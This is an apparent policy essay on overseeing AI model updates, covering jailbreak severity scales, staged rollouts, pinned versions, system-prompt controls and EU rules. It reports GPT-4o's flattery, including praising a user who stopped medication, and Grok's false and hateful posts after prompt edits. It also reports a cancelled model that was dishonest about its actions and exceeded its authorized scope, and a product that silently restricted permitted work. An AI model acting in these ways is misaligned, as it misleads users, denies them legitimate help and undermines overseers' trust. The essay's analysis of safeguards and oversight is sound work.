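
Someone has to decide which safety problems are serious. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft severity scale developed with other companies. The scale scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can find the technique. Raters add the scores, and the highest totals fall into a critical band called CJS-4. Raters can move a jailbreak up if the total understates the danger, SecurityBrief UK reported. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks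 across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a shared rating of this kind in November 2026.

The Amazon jailbreak would probably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. Under such a rule, it might have gone through the ordinary route, and Fable 5 might have stayed online. But Anthropic did the comparisons with weaker models itself and had a strong interest in the result, so the overseer should be able to change the score.

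Parts of the rule already exist as voluntary promises. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It has not promised to finish tests by a deadline or to withdraw a fix that misses one. Other developers have promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies tend to commit to "developing" mitigations without specifying them in advance, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. An envelope should name the person who can invoke the emergency rule.

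Only access limits, prompt rules and classifier updates should qualify for same-day release. They can stop the immediate harm, and the developer can remove them cleanly. A fine-tune could follow and get priority for testing, but it would still have to be tested.

Three weeks seems a fair deadline for the tests. In June, the government lifted its order 18 days after issuing it, and in that time Anthropic built the classifier and CAISI tested it. By the deadline, the developer would have to report the block rate on new variants, the effect on harmless requests and the results on the cases it set aside.

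If the developer misses the testing deadline, permission to offer the affected function should by default lapse along with the fix, because letting only the fix lapse would bring the flaw back. The developer would then have to switch the function off or send its requests to a weaker model until the tests are done. It would lose customers in the meantime, which gives it a reason to test on time. A hospital or a security team may depend on the function, so the overseer should be able to grant one extension and say publicly why.

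This still puts honest developers at a slight disadvantage, because the clock starts only when they report a flaw. Letting outsiders start it would help. Anthropic now accepts reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish them after agreeing on the timing. But most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. An envelope could require a channel like Anthropic's and count the three weeks from the day a confirmed report arrives.

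### Ordinary updates labeled as fixes

Once a fast route exists, people will be tempted to use it for other changes. Calling an update a safeguard change isn't enough to show that it belongs there. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August change that made the classifier block far fewer requests. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, retraining it and checking that it still caught dangerous requests. If updates qualified by title, a developer could have loosened a biology safeguard overnight.

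The emergency route should therefore cover only changes that restrict what the system will do. Removing an emergency block loosens those restrictions, so it should require the ordinary tests.

Restrictions can also be self-serving. At launch, Fable 5 limited its usefulness on requests about developing frontier language models without telling users. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard, and it may slow reckless developers, but it also makes the product worse for competitors. After complaints, Anthropic made the limits visible. It admitted to Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred no such refusals. An emergency rule should require the developer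 to tell users when a new restriction affects their request, except where telling them would help an attacker.

Several checks would expose an update mislabeled as a safety fix. The developer should have a dated record of the flaw from before it started work on the fix. The update should change little outside its declared scope, and Usama and Qadir's leakage test can measure this for decisions such as whether to refuse. Scores on dangerous capability tests and general benchmarks should not rise by more than chance would explain, because blocking a jailbreak doesn't make a model better at mathematics.

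Bundling is harder to spot. A developer could add 2,000 refusal examples to a large training run that also improves coding, and truthfully describe the result as containing a safety fix. The overseer could ask for a second version trained without the refusal examples. If that version differs from the old model almost as much as the released one does, most of the change came from the ordinary update. Repeating a large run takes a lot of compute, so it is simpler to require that a fix start from the deployed weights and use only data related to the flaw.

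The overseer should also count how often each developer uses the emergency route. Safety updates made up less than 5% of the updates in The Future Society's changelogs. A developer that sends a third of its updates through the route therefore either has a product with many safety flaws or is labeling updates as safety fixes too freely, and it should lose access to the route until it can show which.

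## Releasing an update in stages and taking it back

Most updates aren't emergencies, so the developer can release them slowly. Tests before release only cover what someone thought to check. A gradual release gives the developer a chance to notice other problems while the update has reached few people.

Experienced staff first use the new version and look for anything odd. The developer then runs an A/B test, sending a small random share of its traffic to the new version and comparing the results with the old version's over the same days. If nothing crosses a limit set in advance, the developer increases the share in steps. It keeps the old version ready so that it can switch everyone back, and it tells customers what is changing.

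Even a small share of traffic can expose rare problems. Suppose users complain about 1 conversation in 10,000, and an update doubles that rate. If *p₀* and *p₁* are the old and new rates, an 80% chance of detecting the change takes about

*n = 7.84 × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 235,000*

conversations with each version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a 1% share would have been 5 million people, who would produce that many conversations within a day. But the developer has to be counting the right thing, and that month OpenAI wasn't.

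### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT during the model's first year. One of them made the model more flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that this update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

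An FDA-style impact assessment covers how changes interact, so it would at least have made OpenAI write down what might happen if it rewarded the model for pleasing people. The risk was already known. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that a researcher had described "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Usama and Qadir's leakage test would have been little use, though, because the update's scope was so broad that almost nothing fell outside it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the aim as a better default personality across a variety of tasks.

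OpenAI's offline tests, run before any user sees a model, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a release. An envelope built on those tests would have allowed the update, as would one that covered only catastrophic risks.

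Engineers had made many candidate versions, and they then A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one version, known internally as HH, stood out with users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and also used thumbs-up data as one of the measures in the A/B test. A model that learns to flatter people for approval will do well on a test of approval, and a longer test would only have made the result look more certain. An envelope should therefore bar the developer from using a signal it trained on as the main evidence for release.

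The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. OpenAI writes that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give an account less favorable to OpenAI. Their sources include a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and three employees who described a Slack channel that the team set up to discuss the problem. Both accounts can be true if the warnings never reached the formal review, but that would be a fault in the review.

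OpenAI released the update because its numerical results were good, despite its experts' doubts, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Under an envelope made up only of numerical pass marks, OpenAI would have had no decision to make, because the update had passed. In that respect, a strict envelope would have been worse than OpenAI's actual process, in which someone at least considered the experts' objection.

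The remedy is to let a few named testers delay an update for, say, a week without having to prove anything. The developer would use the week to turn their complaint into a test, which can be quick. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that OpenAI later measured sycophantic answers at 14.5% for GPT-4o and under 6% for GPT-5 in targeted tests. Detecting a gap that large takes only about 200 graded answers from each model. A smaller gap takes more answers, but still far fewer than the number of people who got the update on its first day.

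### Noticing the fault and going back

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users noticed almost immediately. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In a more worrying example, which *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* takes from CNN, a user claimed to have stopped their medication and had a spiritual awakening, and the model answered that it was proud of them.

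OpenAI watched the feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, spreading the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Most users therefore had the new model for two or three days before the prompt edit, and for about four days in total.

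Using the prompt as a stopgap made sense, though prompt edits can cause trouble of their own, as xAI learned with its chatbot Grok. OpenAI's weaker decision was to release the update so quickly. If it had stopped at 5% of users over the weekend, the flattery would have reached about 25 million people a week instead of 500 million. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have noticed the problem at that stage. Participants in the A/B test had liked the model, and the complaints came from vocal users after the full release. People in an A/B test may not know that anything has changed, so they have less reason to discuss it with each other.

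OpenAI also had to decide which old version to restore. It returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, a version from late March, even though GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described in a post as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

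If the previous release already flatters users, a new version that does the same will look normal beside it, which is the problem of small steps again. The developer should keep at least two old versions ready to run, the previous release and the last one that had a full assessment, and compare the update with both. Smaller updates would also help, because a developer that releases better mathematics and a worse personality in one update can't withdraw one without the other.

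### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase. These volunteers would know they were using something new, whereas users in an ordinary A/B test may not, which is a weakness of such tests. OpenAI would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had expected the April update to be subtle and had put too little about it in the release notes.

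One of OpenAI's lessons was that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, that would rule out envelopes, because every update would need a full review. OpenAI's own changes were more modest, adding tests and making it easier to stop a release, and an envelope can include both.

The best evidence that OpenAI kept the main promise came in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model was less lazy but wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorized scope and reporting its actions.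 In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, so cancelling a release over such results is a real change. An envelope handles this kind of failure well, because the tests existed and the old version provided the standard.

A staged release is less useful for finding harms that nobody is measuring. Testing on real user requests is one way to find them, and OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests drawn from production. It also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first and to all paying users over the following days. Starting with a small group exposes fewer people to a harmful update, but companies that use a model for coding probably wouldn't be the first to notice if it praised people for stopping their medication.

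Sycophancy has become less common, at least according to OpenAI's figures. PCWPlus reports that in early measurements of real use, excessive agreement was 69% lower with GPT-5 for free users and 75% lower for paying users. In October 2025, outside psychiatrists judged GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* mentions users who find the sycophancy as bad as ever, but the reporter's five tests didn't support this.

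The improvement took until August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. The article doesn't establish how many of these cases involved a particular version, so nobody can attribute them to the April update, but they are a reason to treat flattery as more than a matter of taste.

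The pressure that led to the April launch is still there. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company with that goal will find it hard to stop a release that users like. Stop conditions are more likely to hold if the developer writes them before seeing the A/B results, and if the people who can invoke them don't report to the person responsible for growth.

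### Notice and pinned versions

ChatGPT's users could not choose which version they got. Businesses that use a model through the programming interface have more control, because many providers offer a pinned version under a dated name. These providers also offer aliases, which are general names that they point at newer models over time.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how much such a name guarantees, using the terms and documentation of five model providers and of Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or a notice period, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. The notice periods that customers rely on are in documentation, which the provider can edit. The study covered only public documents, so enterprise contracts may be stricter.

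| Provider | Stated notice for generally available models | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for a pinned GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 stays until at least September 2027 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1, giving only a removal date |

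Facchini could compare stated and actual notice periods for OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. In one case, Google instead began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8, 2026, and disclosed the change in its changelog. Customers who didn't read the changelog would still be requesting the model by its old name.

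A pinned model may still change. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Only Anthropic promises without restriction to keep a pinned model fixed, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

Facchini asked a pinned version of GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch the same while changing the founder's name and university. In September 2025, founders from elite universities got about €17,000 more than the others. A year later, with identical prompts, they got about €13,000 more. A rerun five weeks later gave nearly the same result as the second test, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the change. The evidence is moderate. The nine measured effects changed as a group, but no single change passed the strictest test, and the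 2025 records don't show which model answered.

Facchini wants providers to identify the exact model version in every response and regulators to require a new audit when the model changes rather than once a year. Both proposals would fit an envelope well. The version record would let customers and overseers check that the developer released what it had tested. Like the baseline, the record should cover the safeguards and settings as well as the weights.

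A pinned model keeps its flaws, which is a good reason not to freeze everything. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer has to be able to add a classifier quickly, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, without waiting six months. It would be reasonable to fix the weights, developer-written prompt and default settings for the life of a pinned version, and to let the developer tighten safeguards at any time if it tells customers the same day. Any other change would need enough notice for customers to run their own tests.

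### Tests run by those who build on a model

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way for customers to check a new model version before using it. The customer writes a "production contract", which lists what the model must do for their product, and sorts its tests into categories by risk. A "compatibility gate" blocks the new version if any category misses its threshold.

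Their example is an assistant that writes code for company databases. The code must pass more than 95% of functional tests and every security check, and all output in the JSON data format must be valid. If the new version fails, the customer can rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback model, and test again. This is close to the modification protocol in an FDA device plan, except that one party writes the tests and another makes the change.

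Separate categories matter because an average can hide a failure. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, code for authentication and databases stayed fairly stable, but structured output varied a lot. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data that a program reading them might not expect. Facchini found that, among founders who received funding, DeepSeek's older model gave elite founders about €30,000 more than others, while its successor gave them only about €9,000 more. But elite founders' advantage in getting funded at all grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A customer that rechecked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

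Chishti and colleagues also found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. They may be right, but chance is at least as good an explanation, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

The same randomness causes false alarms, as it does with a developer's alert line. A model with a 97% chance of passing each test will fail a gate that requires more than 95 passes out of 100 about 18% of the time. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and regard calibrating them as an open problem.

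A gate is also worthless unless the customer can keep running the old version while it investigates, and the lack of guaranteed notice puts that at risk. A small company may not have the staff for any of this, and thousands of customers testing the same update separately would waste a lot of effort.

The developer could collect some of those tests and run them before release. The Future Society imagines a startup whose mental health assistant begins echoing patients' wishes after a routine model update. A company like that would probably have a test in which a patient stops taking medication, and OpenAI could have run it on HH in an afternoon. Some customers won't want to hand their prompts to a supplier that may also compete with them. The developer also must not train on the tests it receives, because passing them would then mean little. An independent testing body could hold the tests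 and report only the scores.

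## Controlling changes to system prompts

Gradual release works only if staff treat each change as a release, and they may not see an edit to the system prompt as one. An edit like OpenAI's stopgap for GPT-4o's flattery needs no training run and can reach every user as soon as an employee saves it. Such edits also take no special skill, and engineers, product managers and support staff may all have reasons to make them. The triggers in developers' safety frameworks mostly concern gains in capability, so an edit that changes the political slant of a chatbot's answers wouldn't set one off.

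xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public failures with prompts in 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, answers people in public on X, the social network that Musk also owns, so strangers saw the results quickly.

### Two edits without permission

In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore any source that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk wasn't involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

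Users found the line because xAI had made Grok's prompts public, and the company removed it after they complained. The Decoder (2025) reported the complaints and xAI's confirmation on February 23. Nolan calls the censorship brief but does not say when it began. Babuschkin promised no new controls, saying that "the system is working as it should". He had a point about openness, but the check relied on people outside the company reading the instructions after they went live.

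The next edit came on May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Users noticed, and CNBC got the same kind of answer when it tested Grok. The false claims continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

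xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It didn't name the person. By then the company had a review process for prompt changes, but the editor got around it.

According to IT-Online, xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

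### The July changes

xAI changed Grok's instructions again over the July 4 weekend, this time openly. The new published prompt had Grok "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes. It also had Grok assume that some information from the media was biased, Fortune (2025) reported. Users soon noticed a shift to the right. Grok told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

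On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot as someone celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and tagged an X account that appears unrelated to her, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI blamed a different change. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update to upstream code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Staff ran ablations, meaning that they removed lines to see which ones mattered, and found three culprits. One described Grok as unafraid to offend the politically correct. Another had it reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third had it reply like a human and keep the exchange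 engaging. Given a thread full of hate speech, Grok joined in.

The update was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI says that it saw the bad answers that morning and immediately began investigating, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff knew. They could have undone every change from the previous day before looking for the lines responsible.

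Outsiders can't determine how much the weekend edit contributed. xAI evidently didn't think it was the main cause, because on July 15 it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. But the edit did have an effect of its own. The New York Times ran Grok with xAI's prompts from different times and asked each version the same 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The May version declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, Grok said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

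By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A business version that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. A newspaper measured the effect of the edits using only public access and a short list of questions, and xAI could have done the same before each edit.

### Whether the promised remedies held

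Publishing Grok's prompts didn't help in July because the line about offending the politically correct never appeared in their public history, according to Willison in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each one automatically as it went live. Willison (2025) noted that xAI published its next fixes a week after the incident. One addressed Grok giving its surname as Hitler by instructing it to distrust outside sources about its own identity.

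At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's tracker page *grok-prompts* showed that xAI had last updated its public collection of prompts six months earlier. An outsider can't tell from that whether xAI had stopped changing the prompts or had stopped publishing the changes.

When the published text is accurate, it can expose a bad rule. In January 2026, during a scandal over sexual images that Grok had generated, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* examined Grok's public safety rules. They banned sexual material involving children but also required Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. Reporters could read this rule because xAI had published it, but the company had left it in place for two months.

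xAI may have kept its promise to review edits to the prompt, since it didn't blame the July posts on an employee who had skipped review. But in July the prompt changed because of an edit to the code that assembles it, and a reviewer might not have realized that the edit would bring back old instructions.

The monitoring promise has the weakest record. Two months after making it, xAI left the July update running for 16 hours. In March 2026, X was investigating another batch of "hate-filled, racist posts" from Grok, Sky News reported. X and xAI didn't immediately comment, and Reuters couldn't verify Sky's video (Reuters, *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot*, 2026). Users had prompted these posts, so an edit may not have caused them.

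Other developers published less than xAI had promised. In July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems. By April 2026, Willison (2026) considered Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, but Willison had to split the page into separate files and compare them to see what had changed between versions.

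### A tested edit that still did harm

Anthropic also had trouble with a prompt in April 2026, in its coding product Claude Code. Because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, staff added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company tested the change for several weeks, found no loss of quality and released it with the model on April 16.

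After users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One instruction lowered scores on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had written it to correct a habit of Opus 4.7, but it also hurt coding quality in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic removed it on April 20, after four days.

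Two other changes made the problem harder to find. In March Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and later that month a bug began causing the model to lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. None of the three changes altered the model's weights. They affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked ordinary at first.

A 3% drop is also hard to detect. Suppose that it means a fall from 60% to 57% on a set of coding tasks. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about

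*n = 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200*

attempts with each version of the prompt, or about 25,000 in all for three models. Running both prompts on the same tasks would reduce that number. Still, a sentence that took a minute to write may need as much testing as a small fine-tune. Anthropic also found that the instruction did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, so a developer has to test the whole prompt as users will get it.

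After Anthropic announced that it had reversed the edit, Reddit users reported that the word limits were still in their prompt, according to InfoQ (2026). They may have been running an old version of the program, because the correction came in a software update.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to apply instructions written for one model only to that model. Changes that might make the product less capable will also get a trial period and a gradual release. These are good controls, but Anthropic had to learn that it needed them, even after testing the original edit for weeks.

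### Controls for each kind of fault

The February and May edits to Grok were made without permission. The weekend edit to Grok and the word limits in Claude Code had permission, but the developers tested them too little or with the wrong tests. Controls that prevent unauthorized edits do little to prevent inadequate testing, and vice versa.

| Control | Edit without permission | Permitted edit, badly tested |
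|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Only a few named people can put a prompt live | Little effect |
| Two-person review | Stops an employee acting alone | Catches obvious mistakes |
| Change log | Shows who made the edit and when | Helps staff match a complaint to an edit |
| Fixed test set | Little effect if the editor can skip it | The main defense |
| Automatic reversal | Shortens the damage | Shortens the damage if the monitor measures the right thing |

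Access rights and review need software to enforce them. In May, an employee got around xAI's review process. The server that sends prompts to the model should refuse any text without two approvals on record, whoever submits it. It should also compare the fixed text it is about to send with the approved copy, using a hash like the one in Usama and Qadir's leakage test. That would have caught the July code update, because the old instructions would have changed the hash even though nobody had edited the prompt file. The hash would have to exclude parts that vary between conversations, such as the date or the user's post.

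Someone may have good reason to edit a prompt at 3 a.m., so a second approver has to be on call. Review is weaker when the company's owner wants the change. In June 2025 Musk publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and the Times found that some edits followed his complaints directly. An xAI engineer asked to approve such an edit is unlikely to refuse. It is harder to approve a failing edit when the company has set the pass mark beforehand and outsiders can see the results.

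A fixed test set has to cover how people use the product. The Times' questions would have caught the political shift, but probably not "MechaHitler", which depended on Grok copying the tone of hateful threads. Tests for a bot that replies on X should include such threads, along with ordinary questions about baseball to check that it stays on the subject. The developer should add a test after each incident and keep the old ones so that results stay comparable.

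To make reversal automatic, the developer could keep 5% of users on the old prompt for the first day and have a program compare the two groups' answers. Suppose that 1 answer in 10,000 normally mentions South Africa, and an edit raises that to 1 in 20. A sample of 1,000 answers would then contain about 50 mentions, where it would normally contain none, so the program could restore the old prompt within minutes. A news story about South Africa would raise the number in both groups, so it would not cause a false alarm.

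A comparison like that would probably have missed the February edit, which only made Grok leave out some sources. Users caught the edit by reading the prompt, which is the best argument for publishing prompts automatically, with a dated record of each change. The comparison would also have needed thousands of graded coding tasks to detect the harm from the word limits, so for an edit like that the developer has to rely on tests before release.

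## What current rules require when a model is updated

xAI's promises about Grok's prompts were voluntary, as are most of the controls that developers put on their own updates. Governments have started to add rules. The EU has the most detailed ones, in a code of practice that supplements the AI Act. California requires a public report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, and a US executive order from June 2026 invites developers to show new models to the government before release.

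### Triggers in the EU code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code that supplies the detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show compliance some other way.

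*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, puts the rules for updates in its safety chapter. Before releasing a model, a developer carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the versions on the market, the system prompt, the test results and the developer's reasons for finding the risks acceptable.

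Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. A developer might write that its finding on hacking no longer holds if the model solves more than 40% of a named set of tasks, or if customers get a budget above 25 million tokens. These conditions would be triggers like those in a change envelope, and the developer would have set them before making any change. But the code doesn't require numbers, so a developer could instead write "a significant increase in capability".

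After release, Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at "trigger points", which the developer chooses and justifies in its safety framework. The developer can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or new tools. Automated tests are enough. If the results are worrying, the developer has to test more widely or repeat the full assessment.

Measure 7.6 is the one that can delay a release. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risks. Examples include one of the stated conditions coming true, a serious incident, and a material change in the model's abilities or behavior through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a new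 full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change, though it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

This covers more than most developers' own triggers do. A company that raised its token cap tenfold without changing the weights would at least have to check whether its old finding still held. The examples don't mention loosening a safeguard, but the general test would cover it wherever the developer's reasons depended on that safeguard. A fix that only restricts the model wouldn't normally undermine those reasons, so the developer could release it at once.

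The code is vaguer about flaws discovered after release. It gives the developer "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report, without specifying a number of days. The developer must also restrict or withdraw the model "as necessary" if the risks are no longer acceptable.

For a full assessment, the code suggests giving the evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks, so a developer that concludes its update is material will probably delay the release by a month.

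### The exemption for similarly safe models

Some updates qualify for lighter treatment under Appendix 2.2, which covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must usually have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have the report on it. A model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can also be the reference, but current frontier models are too capable to qualify by comparison with one that old.

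The developer has to show three things for each risk:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, abilities, behavior or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

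The last condition is useful because a benchmark can miss a damaged safeguard, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's lost refusals on DNA screening. OpenAI could not have used the exemption once it knew of that fault, but before SecureBio reported it, the company might have believed in good faith that the model qualified.

The developer must still do its own assessment of an exempt model, but it doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators, publish a summary of the report or send the AI Office a new report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models. Skipping the independent evaluators probably saves the most time, but they are also the people most likely to find a difference the developer doesn't know about.

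A series of small changes is a problem here too, because the criteria don't clearly prevent a developer from using an exempt model as the reference for the next one, provided the developer completed the required assessment and filed a report. The code has no equivalent of the US rule on 510(k) predicates, which closes this gap for medical devices.

If a reference model turns out to be less safe than its developer thought, the code gives the developer six months to find another reference model or complete all the steps it had skipped. Six months is a long time for a company that releases updates monthly.

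### How close this comes to an envelope

The code has counterparts to most parts of an FDA device plan. The Model Report records a baseline, and the conditions under Measure 7.2 can serve as triggers. Developers must describe, at a high level, how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, which resembles the FDA's description of modifications. They must also define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements.

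The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market but doesn't have to approve it first. The developer has five business days after confirming an updated report to submit it. Measure 7.7 allows up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and gets an interim report without delay.

The interim report must include the developer's reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results. If the developer confirms its report on the day it releases an update, the AI Office could therefore wait four weeks for the evidence. By then, a developer that releases monthly updates would have the next one ready. The delay applies only to reporting, because the developer must still finish the assessment before releasing a material change.

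The code also lets a signatory release a change it never mentioned, as long as the change doesn't materially undermine the signatory's earlier finding, whereas a device maker needs a new submission for a significant change that its plan doesn't cover. The code doesn't require signatories to set a pass mark for each kind of update.

Still, a developer could create most of an envelope under the code today. It could set numerical Measure 7.2 conditions, state which tests it will run for each kind of change, and put both in a report that the AI Office keeps. The AI Office would not be pre-authorizing changes, but it would have the limits on file and could object to them. This is the easiest route because, unlike proposals to license frontier models, it needs no new law.

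### When an update makes a new model

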